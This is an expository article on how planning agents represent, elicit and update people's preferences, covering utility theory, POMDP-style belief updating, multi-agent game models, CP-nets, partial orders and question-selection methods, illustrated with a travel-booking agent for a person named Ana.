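# Representing people's preferences in multi-agent planning: how they are modelled, elicited, updated and observed

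## What does a planner need to know about the people it plans for?

Multi-agent planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with what several agents, human or artificial, should do over time when each agent's actions affect the others. An agent that plans on behalf of a person needs a model of which outcomes that person prefers, and how strongly. People seldom provide a complete model, so the agent has to build one from their answers to questions and their behaviour. It usually has to act before the model is complete.

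A small example illustrates most of the difficulties. A software agent books travel for Ana, who cares about cheapness and speed. She can go by bus, train or plane, and each option has one score from 0 to 1 for cheapness and another for speed.

| Option | Cheapness | Speed | Ana's utility | Best for her when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 1 | 0 | w | w is above 0.6 |
| Train | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | w is between 0.4 and 0.6 |
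| Plane | 0 | 1 | 1 − w | w is below 0.4 |

Ana's utility is w times cheapness plus (1 − w) times speed, where w is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much cheapness matters to her. The agent knows the scores but not w. If it treats every value of w as equally likely, the bus and the plane each have an expected utility of 0.5 and the train has 0.6, so it books the train. This is the best choice given what the agent knows, but for 80% of the possible values of w, Ana would have preferred the bus or the plane.

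### Why a number can stand for a preference

A preference model is essentially an ordering of outcomes from better to worse. That is enough when the result of every choice is certain, which is rarely true of travel. Brafman and Domshlak's *Preference Handling* describes a flight as a lottery over arrival times, because the passenger can choose the airline but not the hour of landing. A lottery here is any set of outcomes, each with a probability.

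Suppose Ana's w is 0.7, so the bus is worth 0.7 to her, the train 0.6 and the plane 0.3. Suppose also that the bus company sometimes cancels, in which case she has to fly. A planner can't tell from her ranking of the three options whether she should risk the bus, but it can work this out from the values: the bus is a better choice than the train if the chance of cancellation is below 25%.

This calculation needs a justification, and the utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern provides one. It rests on four axioms about a person's preferences among lotteries:

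- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person finds the first at least as good as the second, or the second at least as good as the first, or both.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Someone who breaks this rule might pay a little for each of a series of trades and end up holding the ticket they started with.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
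- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then a chance p of A, with C otherwise, is at least as good as the same chance of B, with C otherwise. If Ana prefers the train to the plane, she also prefers "the train, or home if there is a strike" to "the plane, or home if there is a strike", provided the strike is equally likely in both.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function u assigns each outcome a number, its utility, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Expected utility is the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) proves the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. The axioms describe consistent preferences, but people's choices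 often violate them, especially independence.

The theorem also suggests a way to measure u. The planner assigns 0 to Ana's worst option, the plane, and 1 to her best, the bus. It then offers her a choice between a certain seat on the train and a gamble between the bus and the plane, and finds the chance of the bus at which she is indifferent. For Ana that chance is 75%, so the train's value is 0.75. The values 1, 0.75 and 0 differ from 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, but they always lead to the same choices because one set is the other multiplied by a positive constant and shifted. The theorem fixes utility only up to this choice of scale and zero point.

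A utility therefore has no absolute size, and the theorem gives no way to compare one person's utilities with another's. If Ana's colleague Ben has the same ranking and accepts the same gambles, the bus may still delight one of them and be only the least bad option for the other. The theorem also does not imply that utility is a weighted sum. The weighted sum is a further assumption, one of several possible, and it requires Ana to rank speeds the same way at every price.

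### From one choice to a plan

Booking a trip takes several steps. The agent searches, holds a fare, pays, and rebooks if a connection fails. The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP, in which an agent acts step by step and always sees the current state of the world. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by four things:

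- a set of states, here the tickets Ana holds, the fares still open and the time;
- a set of actions, such as holding a fare or paying for it;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a), the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. The state therefore has to include anything from the past that still matters. If Ana minds a second delay more than a first, the state must include a count of delays.

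A solution to an MDP is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. Unlike an itinerary, it also covers the cases where something goes wrong. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … of the rewards at successive steps, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that a γ below 1 keeps the sum finite even if the task never ends, and puts more weight on early rewards. With γ at 0.95, a train worth 0.6 counts for 0.57 if the agent books it one step later. For a task of known length, a modeller can set γ to 1. The choice of γ is partly a claim about Ana, since it determines how much the model assumes she minds waiting.

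In a plan with many steps, the sum of rewards takes the role that utility has in a single choice. The four axioms are enough for a utility over whole histories, but *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) requires another axiom to represent the same preferences with a reward that depends only on the agent's most immediate experience. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes from this that a goal involving incomparable outcomes cannot be expressed as such a reward.

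### What the agent cannot see

An MDP assumes that the agent sees the whole state, but the booking agent cannot see w or whether the bus will run. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds two elements to the four above: a set of observations the agent can receive, and an observation function O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability of observation o when action a has led to state s′.

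Since the agent does not know the state, it keeps a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that acting on the most probable state alone is not sufficient in general, and Ana's case is an example. Suppose w is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, with probabilities 0.35, 0.25 and 0.40. An agent that assumed the most probable value, 0.8, would book the bus. But the train is the better choice, because averaged over the whole belief the bus is worth 0.515 and the train 0.6.

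After each action and observation the agent revises its belief by Bayes' rule. The new probability of state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b).

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action. The factor O then weights each state by how likely the observation is in that state, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the rule with a robot in a row of four cells, where the third cell is the goal and the other three look alike. At first the robot gives each of those three a probability of one third. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise takes it west. If the end of the row blocks a move, the robot stays where it is. After the first move, but before the robot looks, the four cells have probabilities of 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3. The robot does not see the goal, so the third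 cell's probability drops to zero and the others grow in proportion, to 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After it moves east a second time and again does not see the goal, the last cell has a probability of 0.736.

The same method works for preferences. Murphy notes that a fixed quantity the agent cannot see can count as a hidden part of the state. For preferences, that quantity is the reward parameter, usually written θ, which determines a person's reward function. Ana's θ is w. As long as w does not change, the agent updates its belief by multiplying the old probability of each value of w by the probability of the observation under that value, then rescaling.

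Suppose the agent thinks the bus's utility to Ana is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, each with probability one third, and assumes that she would take the bus with probability 0.1, 0.2 or 0.8 respectively. When it learns that she took the bus on her last trip, it updates the probabilities of the three utilities to 1/11, 2/11 and 8/11. The expected utility of the bus rises from 0.5 to 0.69, and the agent now books the bus instead of the train.

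The utility theorem leaves the scale of utilities free, so averaging over different values of w requires a convention that makes the utilities of the different possible Anas comparable. The formula makes the two weights sum to 1. Another convention would give each possible Ana's best option a 1 and her worst a 0, and the bus and the train would then tie at 0.73 on the same belief. Both conventions are consistent with the theorem, so the modeller has to choose.

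### Several agents, each with its own view

A POMDP has one decision-maker, but it can describe an agent that helps a person if the person's behaviour follows a fixed pattern, because the person is then part of the environment. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to train an assistant against a fixed model of a human player. If Ana chooses her actions based on what the agent does, the model needs two decision-makers.

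Amato's (2024) *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* defines a decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, as a model in which each agent has its own actions and receives its own observations, while the transitions and a single shared reward depend on what all the agents do. Each agent follows a local policy, which maps the history of its own actions and observations to its next action. For example, Ana might learn that her meeting has moved to the afternoon just as the agent sees the last cheap train seat go. Both want the trip to go well, but each has to act without the other's news unless the other passes it on.

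With one agent, the model reduces to a POMDP, or to an MDP if that agent sees the full state. Planning is much harder when agents have separate views. With two actions, two possible observations and three steps, a single agent has 128 deterministic policies, and a pair of agents has 16,384 combinations of policies.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) models a person and an AI assistant as the two players in a Dec-POMDP. The reward depends on θ, which only the person observes. In Ana's case, she knows w, the agent does not, and they share the same reward.

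### Principals, stakeholders, assistants and delegates

Ana is the agent's principal, the person it acts for. An organisation can also be a principal, such as an employer whose software books all staff travel. A stakeholder is anyone whose interests the plan affects, whether or not an agent acts for them. The colleague who has to fetch Ana from the station at midnight is a stakeholder, and so is the traveller who wanted the seat she got. Their interests influence the plan only if a modeller writes them into the reward or if Ana cares about them.

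An assistant is an artificial agent that shares its principal's aims but does not fully know them, and a delegate is one that deals with other parties on its principal's behalf. One program can do both jobs. It is an assistant when it asks Ana how much she would pay for a hotel room, and a delegate when it bargains with the hotel's software. The assistant needs Ana's price limit to serve her, but the delegate may cost her money by revealing it. The two jobs also call for different models. Because the hotel does not share Ana's reward, the bargaining is a partially observable stochastic game rather than a Dec-POMDP. Amato notes that rewards may differ between agents in this wider class.

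### Eliciting, updating and observing

An agent that does not know w faces three separate problems: what to ask, how to revise its belief about w given the answer, and how to interpret evidence it did not ask for.

Elicitation means learning a person's preferences by asking them questions or offering them choices. Suppose the agent starts again with every value of w equally likely and asks Ana whether she would rather take the bus or the train. She answers "the train", so w is below 0.6. The average value of w is now 0.3, which makes the plane worth 0.7 and the train 0.6, so the agent books the plane, which the question did not mention. If it had asked about the train and the plane, the same answer would have led it to book the bus. In a POMDP, asking a question is an action like any other. It takes time and changes the agent's belief, and Kaelbling and colleagues do not distinguish between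 actions that gather information and actions that change the world.

Updating turns an answer into a new belief. In the simplest scheme that Brafman and Domshlak describe, a person's statement rules out some preference models, and the remaining ones share the probability. The scheme assumes that the person never misspeaks. Suppose instead that the agent assumes Ana gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. If she answers "the train" to the first question, the plane is worth 0.67 and the agent still books it. If the agent assumes she errs 30% of the time, the plane's value falls to 0.59 and the train is the better booking. The same answer to the same question can therefore lead to different bookings, depending on how the agent assumes Ana's answers relate to her preferences.

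Observation concerns what evidence the agent gets and how much it can learn from it. Ana's last bus trip moved the agent's belief strongly towards a high w because the agent assumed she could have travelled another way. If no train or plane ran that day, she would have taken the bus whatever her w, so the trip is no evidence about her preferences. An agent that sees her ticket but not the timetable cannot tell whether she had a choice, so it needs a belief about her options as well as about w.

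## How can preferences be written into a model with several agents?

People must be able to state a preference model, and a planner must be able to compute with it. Numerical models give every outcome a score. Ordinal and logical models record comparisons or rules, which people find easier to supply than scores. However, these models often leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. When several agents plan, the modeller also has to decide who knows whose preferences.

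### Numerical forms

An additive function scores each attribute of an outcome separately and adds the scores: V(x₁, …, xₙ) = V₁(x₁) + … + Vₙ(xₙ). Ana's weighted sum of cheapness and speed has this form. Brafman and Domshlak (2009) point out in *Representing, Eliciting, and Reasoning with Preferences* that additive functions are easy to specify. For a trip with ten yes-or-no attributes, an unrestricted function needs a number for each of the 1,024 possible outcomes, while an additive function needs about ten numbers in total. If every combination is available, a planner can pick the best value of each attribute separately.

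The saving depends on the strong assumption that an attribute contributes the same amount whatever the others are. In Brafman and Domshlak's examples, someone who likes sugar in coffee must also like it in tea, and a sunroof worth $1,000 on a Porsche must be worth $1,000 on any other car. Ana's formula also can't distinguish between some gambles. One coin toss might give her either a cheap, fast trip or an expensive, slow one, while another gives her either a cheap, slow trip or an expensive, fast one. If all the scores are 0 or 1, both gambles have an expected utility of 0.5 for every w, so the formula can't represent her preference between them if she especially hates paying a lot for a slow trip.

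Generalised additive functions score small, overlapping groups of attributes instead of scoring each attribute separately. Brafman and Domshlak score a holiday as V₁(location, season) + V₂(season, facilities), so a beach can be worth more in summer. Ten yes-or-no attributes in nine overlapping pairs need 36 numbers. Finding the best outcome becomes a constraint optimisation problem whose difficulty depends on how the groups overlap. Brafman and Domshlak consider these functions unsuitable for lay users.

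In plans with many steps, modellers often score features of each step instead: R(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + θₖφₖ(s, a). Each φ is a measurable quantity, such as euros spent or hours in transit, and each θ is its weight. A policy's expected return is then the same weighted sum of its expected feature totals, discounted if the model discounts rewards. Suppose that, on average, one policy costs Ana 60 euros and takes four hours, while another costs 100 euros and takes two hours. The second is better for her if she values an hour saved at more than 20 euros. Once the planner has these totals, it can compare the two policies for any weights without simulating them again. But a preference has no effect on the plan if the model lacks the feature it depends on, as when Ana dislikes arriving after midnight and nothing in the model records late arrivals.

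If the weights are unknown, the agent's belief about θ amounts to a probability distribution over reward functions, and the modeller has to supply a prior. The distribution describes the agent's uncertainty but does not widen the range of preferences that the features can express. If the agent will learn nothing more before it acts, it can simply choose the best policy for the average θ, because expected return is linear in θ. With every w equally likely, that policy is to take the train, which is worth 0.6. If the agent could learn w before booking, its expected utility would be 0.76. Calculating this gain of 0.16 requires the distribution, not only its average.

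### Ordinal and logical forms

A conditional preference network, or CP-net, needs no numbers. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, ask the person to name, for each variable, the other variables that affect her preference over its values. These are the variable's parents. She then ranks the values for each combination of the parents' values, with all else equal. One of their examples concerns evening dress:

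| Variable | Parents | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Jacket | none | black over white |
| Trousers | none | black over white |
| Shirt | jacket and trousers | red over white if the two match, white over red if they differ |

To find the best outfit, a planner sets each parent variable before its children and gives each variable its best available value. The result is a black jacket, black trousers and a red shirt. If the black jacket is at the cleaner's, the same procedure gives a white jacket, black trousers and a white shirt. The time this takes grows only in proportion to the number of variables.

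Comparing two outfits can be much harder. One outfit is preferred to another if a series of single changes, each an improvement according to the table, leads from the worse to the better. For example, a wearer who starts with an all-white suit and a red shirt can change the jacket and then the trousers to black to reach the best outfit. No such series connects a black jacket and white trousers with a white jacket and black trousers, so the network leaves them unranked. For yes-or-no variables, the search takes quadratic time if the network is a tree. For some other networks without cycles, the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

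The "all else equal" reading also has consequences the person may not have intended. A black suit with a white shirt ranks above a white jacket with black trousers and a white shirt, although only the second outfit follows the shirt rule, because changing the jacket to black counts as an improvement even when the shirt then no longer matches. Boutilier and colleagues also leave out risk and sequences of decisions.

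A priority ordering ranks objectives instead of outcomes. Lee, Peters and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, study games in which each player has a strict sequence of objectives. A driver at a busy junction might put avoiding collisions first, and consider progress only where it does not increase the risk. The modeller has to measure and order the objectives, but does not have to decide how much of one is worth giving up for another. A strict order can be a drawback, because if Ana's agent ranked arrival time above cost, it would pay any fare to save a minute.

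The order can also be partial. In *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*, Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) count plan B as at least as good as plan A if, for every measure on which B does worse, B does better on some more important measure. In their example, two robots meet in a narrow corridor. Avoiding a collision matters most, while keeping a safe distance and staying inside a marked area are not ranked against each other. Squeezing past inside the area and leaving it to keep a safe distance are therefore both better than a crash, but neither is better than the other.

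Temporal logic describes whole plans with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". It can express preferences like "never change trains after ten at night" or "do not pay for the ticket until the hotel confirms". A planner can translate each formula into a small automaton that tracks the formula's progress, which automatically adds the relevant history to the state. Each automaton can multiply the number of states.

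Few people can write such formulas without help. *Preference Elicitation and Explanation in Iterative Planning* (Sanneman, 2019), a thesis proposal based on watching teams plan for a Mars rover, suggests showing each team member sample plans to label as acceptable or unacceptable. The system would infer formulas from the labels and look for a plan that satisfies as many as possible. Sanneman left open how to weight one member's formulas against another's.

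A plan either satisfies an ordinary formula or violates it, so a slight violation counts the same as a severe one. Lercher and colleagues use a robustness measure, a number whose sign shows whether the plan satisfies the formula and whose size shows by how much. They replace positive values with zero, so a plan gets no credit for exceeding a rule's requirements. The resulting measure can be used in a priority ordering.

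### Who knows whose preferences

Suppose Ana's colleague Ben is going to the same meeting, and they book at the same time without talking. Ben's utility is 1 if they travel together and 0 otherwise. Ana's is her usual utility, plus 0.25 if Ben travels with her. Ben does not know Ana's w, which is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 with probabilities 0.35, 0.25 and 0.40.

In a Bayesian game, John Harsanyi's model of games with private information, w is Ana's type. A player's type is everything they privately know that bears on the decision. Game theorists often write θ for the whole type, not just for its reward parameter. The model lists the players, their actions and possible types, a publicly known probability distribution over types, and each player's utility given all the actions and types. A strategy assigns an action to each of a player's types. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, no player, whatever their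 type, would gain by acting differently while the others keep to their strategies.

This game has three equilibria in which Ben books one option for certain, so the equilibrium concept alone does not determine which ticket he should buy. If he takes the train, Ana joins him whatever her w, because even at 0.8 the train with Ben is worth 0.85 to her and the bus alone is worth 0.8. If he takes the bus, she joins him when w is 0.5 or 0.8, which gives him a 65% chance of company, and neither of the other options would give him a better chance. If he flies, she joins him when w is 0.2 or 0.5, which gives him a 60% chance.

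*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) raises this objection to equilibria in general, and adds that an equilibrium gives an agent no guidance when others may not follow it. Its alternative, the interactive POMDP (I-POMDP), describes the problem from one agent's point of view, here Ben's. His set of states becomes S × M, where S contains the physical states and M the possible models of Ana. A model that treats her as rational consists of her current belief and her frame. Her frame consists of her actions, possible observations, transition and observation functions, reward function and way of totalling rewards over time. The reward function includes w. Her belief can also cover possible models of Ben, including what he believes about her.

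The difference shows when Ben learns that Ana took the train to an earlier meeting that they both attended. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that she expected him on the train and that she had no idea how he would travel. She would have taken the train whatever her w if she expected him there, but only if w was 0.5 if she had no idea. The probability that w is 0.5 therefore rises only from 0.25 to 0.40. If Ben had assumed that she had no idea, he would have concluded that w was certainly 0.5. A type in a Bayesian game can also include beliefs, but modellers usually derive them from the distribution that everyone knows. In an I-POMDP, Ben's belief need not match anyone else's.

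To update his beliefs about Ana, Ben predicts her action under each model of her, then revises the belief inside each model according to what she would have observed. Her frame stays fixed, so Ben can learn w, but w cannot change. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also assume that no agent can see or directly alter another's model, so Ben can influence Ana's beliefs only through what she observes.

In one example game, a tiger hides behind one of two doors, and two agents listen for growls before opening one. Whenever either agent opens a door, the tiger's position becomes random again, so earlier growls no longer help. An ordinary POMDP treats the other agent's door-opening as noise at a fixed rate, whereas an I-POMDP predicts it from that agent's beliefs and rewards. The I-POMDP's plans are at least as good and usually better.

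Beliefs about beliefs can continue without end, so a practical model stops at some level. A level-0 agent treats others as noise, a level-1 agent has beliefs about level-0 agents, and so on. If a level-0 Ana considers Ben equally likely to choose any option, she bases her booking on w alone. A level-1 Ben therefore takes the bus, because that is her most probable choice. A level-2 Ana anticipates this and joins him if w is 0.5 or 0.8. The model now gives Ben a definite choice, but that choice depends on the level the modeller picked. An agent can also mispredict someone who reasons at a deeper level than its model allows.

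Solving these models also takes a lot of computation. With at most M models at each level, a level-l problem requires solving on the order of Mˡ POMDPs, or about 1,000 for ten models and three levels. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) reduces the computation needed for nested beliefs by representing them with random samples, but its method does not address the number of possible policies. A rival method does, but according to *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013), the size of that method's beliefs grows exponentially with how far ahead the other agent plans.

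Multi-agent influence diagrams, which Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced in 2001, represent a game as a graph. Its nodes are chance events, decisions and utilities, and each decision or utility belongs to one agent. An arrow into a decision means that the agent knows the value of the node at the arrow's start when it decides. In the example, w is a chance node with arrows to Ana's booking and her utility, but not to Ben's booking.

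The graph also shows which decisions a planner has to solve together. Ana's and Ben's best strategies depend on each other, so the planner can't solve either one first. If Ben books first and Ana sees his ticket, the graph gains an arrow from his booking to hers. The planner can then work out her best reply to each ticket and use those replies to choose Ben's ticket. He takes the train because she will take it too, whatever the value of her w. If Ben were an assistant that shared Ana's reward, the model would be an assistance game.

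### When preferences leave outcomes unranked

*Representing and Reasoning with Multi-Stakeholder Qualitative Preference Queries* (Basu, Honavar and colleagues, 2023) combines the preferences of several stakeholders, each stated in a language such as CP-nets, in a graph. Each arrow runs from a worse outcome to a better one and is labelled with the stakeholders who hold that preference. A user can ask which outcomes of one kind a group prefers to outcomes of another kind. The group must prefer each answer to at least one outcome of the second kind, and must not prefer any outcome of the second kind to that answer.

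What "the group prefers" means is a separate choice. Under consensus semantics, an outcome has to be in every stakeholder's own answer. Collaborative semantics are looser, and some versions join one person's preferences to another's. In their example, two security teams decide which software vulnerabilities to handle first:

- The response team ranks a flaw with published exploit code above the same flaw without it, and ranks an exploitable flaw higher still if no fix exists.
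- The patching team ranks an unfixed flaw that is simple to attack but has no published code above an unfixed one that has code but is complex to attack.

Chaining these preferences together ranks a simple, unfixed flaw without code above a complex, fixable flaw without code, which neither team's preferences imply on their own. Basu and colleagues recommend chaining for groups whose members each have part of the relevant expertise. When the user asks which flaws outrank those without published code, the four collaborative semantics return three to five of the eight possible kinds of flaw. Queries over eight attributes took less than two seconds, but the number of outcomes grows exponentially with the number of attributes. These queries show how the stakeholders' preferences relate but do not combine them into one objective.

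*Posetal Games* (Zanardi, Zardini and colleagues, 2021) studies strategic players whose preferences are partial priority orderings. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can reach an outcome it strictly prefers by changing only its own action. The paper gives two sufficient conditions for an equilibrium without randomisation to exist when each player has finitely many actions. *Nash Equilibrium in Games on Graphs with Incomplete Preferences* (2024) considers two players with incomplete preferences over temporal goals, and proves that equilibria exist when their preferences fully agree, partly agree or completely conflict.

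One preference refines another if it keeps all of the other's strict preferences, whether or not it adds more. A modeller can refine a preference by ranking two unranked measures, by merging them into a score that rises with both, or by adding new measures below the existing ones. If Ana leaves cheapness and speed unranked, none of the bus, the train and the plane beats another, so all three are acceptable. Merging the two measures with w set to 0.7 leaves only the bus acceptable.

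Refining the players' preferences can remove equilibria but cannot add them. If a joint action is not an equilibrium, some player strictly prefers to switch. A refinement keeps that strict preference, so the joint action is still not an equilibrium. The theorem does not guarantee that any equilibrium remains, and it does not cover changes that overturn an existing preference, such as moving w from 0.7 to 0.5, which replaces the bus with the train.

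Lercher and colleagues, who credit the theorem to Zanardi and colleagues, apply it to ships. The international collision rules cover pairs of vessels, so a ship that meets two others may have to hold its course for one and turn for the other. The legal ordering in their model puts avoiding collisions above both duties and leaves the duties unranked. They simulated three vessels, each with 41 possible trajectories, and refined the preferences step by step:

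| Preferences in the model | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Legal rules only | 102 |
| Each vessel's own goals added below the law | 17 |
| One vessel also ranks giving way above holding course | 11 |
| Another vessel also ranks holding course above giving way | 6 |

A regulator who accepts the first 102 does not need to know the vessels' private goals, provided the vessels keep the law's priorities. In this model, "legal" means that each vessel breaks the rules as little as it can given what the others do, so legal behaviour may still break some rules.

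The theorem also lets the vessels coordinate without revealing their preferences or assigning probabilities to one another's types. Each vessel assumes only those priorities of the others that it can be sure of, such as the legal ones, and lists the equilibria of the resulting game. The joint actions that appear on all the lists are exactly the equilibria of the true game. The three vessels needed 159 messages to coordinate this way. A simpler protocol, in which they took turns choosing a best response, needed about 11, but it does not always reach the equilibrium with the fewest and mildest rule violations.

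## What can be learned by asking people?

Some questions are harder to answer than others, and some answers reveal much more about a person's preferences. The table shows four common kinds of question and the answers Ana would give if her w were 0.7 and she made no mistakes.

| Kind | Question | Answer | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | The train for certain, or an 80% chance of the bus and otherwise the plane? | The gamble | w is above 0.67 |
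| Direct rating | If the plane scores 0 and the bus 100, what does the train score? | 75 | w is 0.7 |
| Trade-off | How much speed would you give up for 0.3 more cheapness? | 0.7 | w is 0.7 |
| Pairwise comparison | Bus or train? | Bus | w is above 0.6 |

The standard gamble is the only one of the four that involves risk. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) uses a version called a bound query, because each answer sets an upper or lower bound on a utility. If Ana also turned down a 70% chance of the bus, w would be below 0.75, so the two answers would place it between 0.67 and 0.75. The planner has to pick the chances carefully. A 50% chance of the bus is worth 0.5 to Ana whatever her w, so she would always take the train and the planner would learn nothing.

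A direct rating is quick, but it need not match the choices a person would make. Ana might give the train 75 because it seems fairly good, then refuse gambles that a value of 75 implies she should accept. An exact answer to a trade-off question determines w, because 0.3 × w must equal 0.7 × (1 − w). This works only if the weighted sum describes her preferences correctly, and in practice the question would have to be about euros and hours. A pairwise comparison is the easiest question for her to answer, but it provides the least information. If she cannot see some feature of the options, we cannot infer from her choice how much she cares about it.

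### Turning comparisons into scores

People asked the same question twice don't always give the same answer. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each option i a score sᵢ and assumes that the person picks i over j with probability

Pr(i over j) = exp(sᵢ) ÷ (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ)).

The odds of choosing i over j are therefore exp(sᵢ − sⱼ) to 1. Suppose Ana picks the bus over the train three times in four, and the train over the plane nine times in ten. The odds are 3 to 1 and 9 to 1, so the bus's score is 1.1 higher than the train's, and the train's is 2.2 higher than the plane's. The model then predicts odds of 27 to 1 for the bus over the plane, a probability of 96%, although she has never compared them. With more data, the modeller looks for the scores that make the recorded answers most probable.

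If Ana actually chose the bus over the plane only 60% of the time, no set of scores would fit all three results. The method also needs some inconsistency in her choices. If she always picks the bus over the train, widening the gap between their scores always improves the fit, so the modeller needs a prior to keep the gap finite.

A planner that knows the options' features can replace each score with β times the option's utility, where a higher β means more consistent answers. The planner can then learn about w from every comparison. With β at 10 and w at 0.7, Ana would choose the bus over the train 73% of the time and over the plane 98% of the time. This is more realistic than assuming she errs 10% of the time on every question, because people make more mistakes when the options are nearly equal. However, comparisons alone can't separate β from the size of the utilities, because someone who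 reports weak preferences consistently gives the same answers as someone who reports strong preferences carelessly.

### Choosing the next question

An agent could keep asking until it knew w precisely, but most of the answers would not change the booking. The expected value of information measures how much a question is likely to improve the decision. Let V(b) be the expected utility of the best option under belief b, and let b_y be the belief after answer y. The value of question q is

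VoI(q) = Σ_y Pr(y | q, b) × V(b_y) − V(b).

Suppose every w is equally likely. The train is then the best booking, with an expected utility of 0.6. If the agent asks "bus or train?", Ana will say "bus" with probability 0.4, and the bus is then worth 0.8 on average. If she says "train", the agent books the plane, because its average of 0.7 beats the train's 0.6. Asking therefore raises expected utility from 0.6 to 0.74, a gain of 0.14. After she says "train", the follow-up question "plane or train?" would add only another 0.03. If the agent estimates that each interruption lowers utility by 0.05, it should ask the first question and skip the second.

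Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply this rule to language-model agents in *Value of Information*. The model estimates its own belief about what the user wants, simulates the possible answers to each candidate question, and asks the most valuable question if its value exceeds the cost of asking. They compared the rule with asking a fixed number of questions and with asking until the model's confidence passes a threshold. Across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Unlike a confidence threshold, the rule accounts for the stakes. In their tasks, a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as correctly guessing an animal, so the same gain in accuracy justified more questions.

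The calculation requires a probability for every w. Minimax regret does not. An option's regret, for a given w, is the amount by which the best option would have been better. Its maximum regret is the largest such loss over all the values of w that fit the answers so far:

MR(x) = max over w of [best available utility under w − utility of x under w].

The agent recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret. Boutilier and colleagues describe it as the choice the agent would regret least if an adversary picked the user's utility function. The table shows how this works for Ana.

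| What Ana has said | Possible w | Bus | Train | Plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 1 | 1 | **0.4** | 1 |
| Bus over train | 0.6 to 1 | **0** | 0.4 | 1 |
| Train over bus | 0 to 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | **0.2** |
| Train over bus, train over plane | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 | **0** | 0.2 |
| Train over bus, plane over train | 0 to 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | **0** |

At the start, the train could be at most 0.4 worse than the best option, while the bus and the plane could each be up to 1 worse. If Ana prefers the bus to the train, one question settles the choice. If she prefers the train, the agent recommends the plane, with a maximum regret of 0.2, and a second question, "plane or train?", settles the choice. *RIGA* (2023) describes the general procedure, which is to keep asking until the smallest maximum regret falls below a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.25, the agent would stop after the first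 answer.

The best first question depends on how many questions the agent can ask. If it can ask only one, "bus or plane?" is better. The answer never settles Ana's choice, but either answer leaves a maximum regret of only 0.1, and the question's expected value is 0.15. If the agent must settle her choice, it should start with "bus or train?", which makes a second question unnecessary 40% of the time. A rule that looks only one question ahead can't take the second question into account.

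With dozens of unknown utilities, finding a good question is harder. Boutilier and colleagues tested several strategies. "Halve largest gap" asks about whichever utility has the widest range of possible values, and has the best theoretical guarantees. "Current solution" considers only the utilities that affect the comparison between the recommended option and the rival that could beat it by the most. This strategy worked much better in practice because it skipped questions that could not affect the decision.

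The value of information is only as accurate as the prior used to compute it. Minimax regret, in the form above, gives an improbable w as much influence as a likely one and treats every answer as correct. If Ana's w is 0.5 and she says "bus" by mistake, the agent reports zero regret and books a trip that is 0.1 worse for her than the train.

A choice settled for one set of options may also reopen when the options change. Suppose Ana has said she prefers the bus to the train, and a coach then appears with a cheapness of 0.9 and a speed of 0.3. The coach is better for her than the bus if w is below 0.75, but the agent knows only that w is at least 0.6, so it cannot tell which is better for her. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) raises this objection to minimax regret, and instead estimates each stakeholder's weights closely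 enough to reuse them as the available policies change. *VISTA* (2026) also looks beyond a single decision. It selects the question expected to reveal most about a person's answers to a set of target questions, and stops when the best remaining question is expected to reveal only a small fraction of what the first was.

### Asking while the plan is under way

In many elicitation methods, all the questions come before the plan starts. One example is Craig Boutilier's 2002 POMDP, which weighs the expected reward of each question. But a tour guide who meets a visitor for an afternoon can't begin with a long questionnaire, and some questions only make sense once the tour has started. *Within Task Preference Elicitation in Net Benefit Planning*, by Lindsay, Craenen and Petrick, therefore treats questions as actions inside the plan. Each question has a cost and may have a condition, such as being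 at a museum before asking about museums. The solution is a plan that branches depending on the answers.

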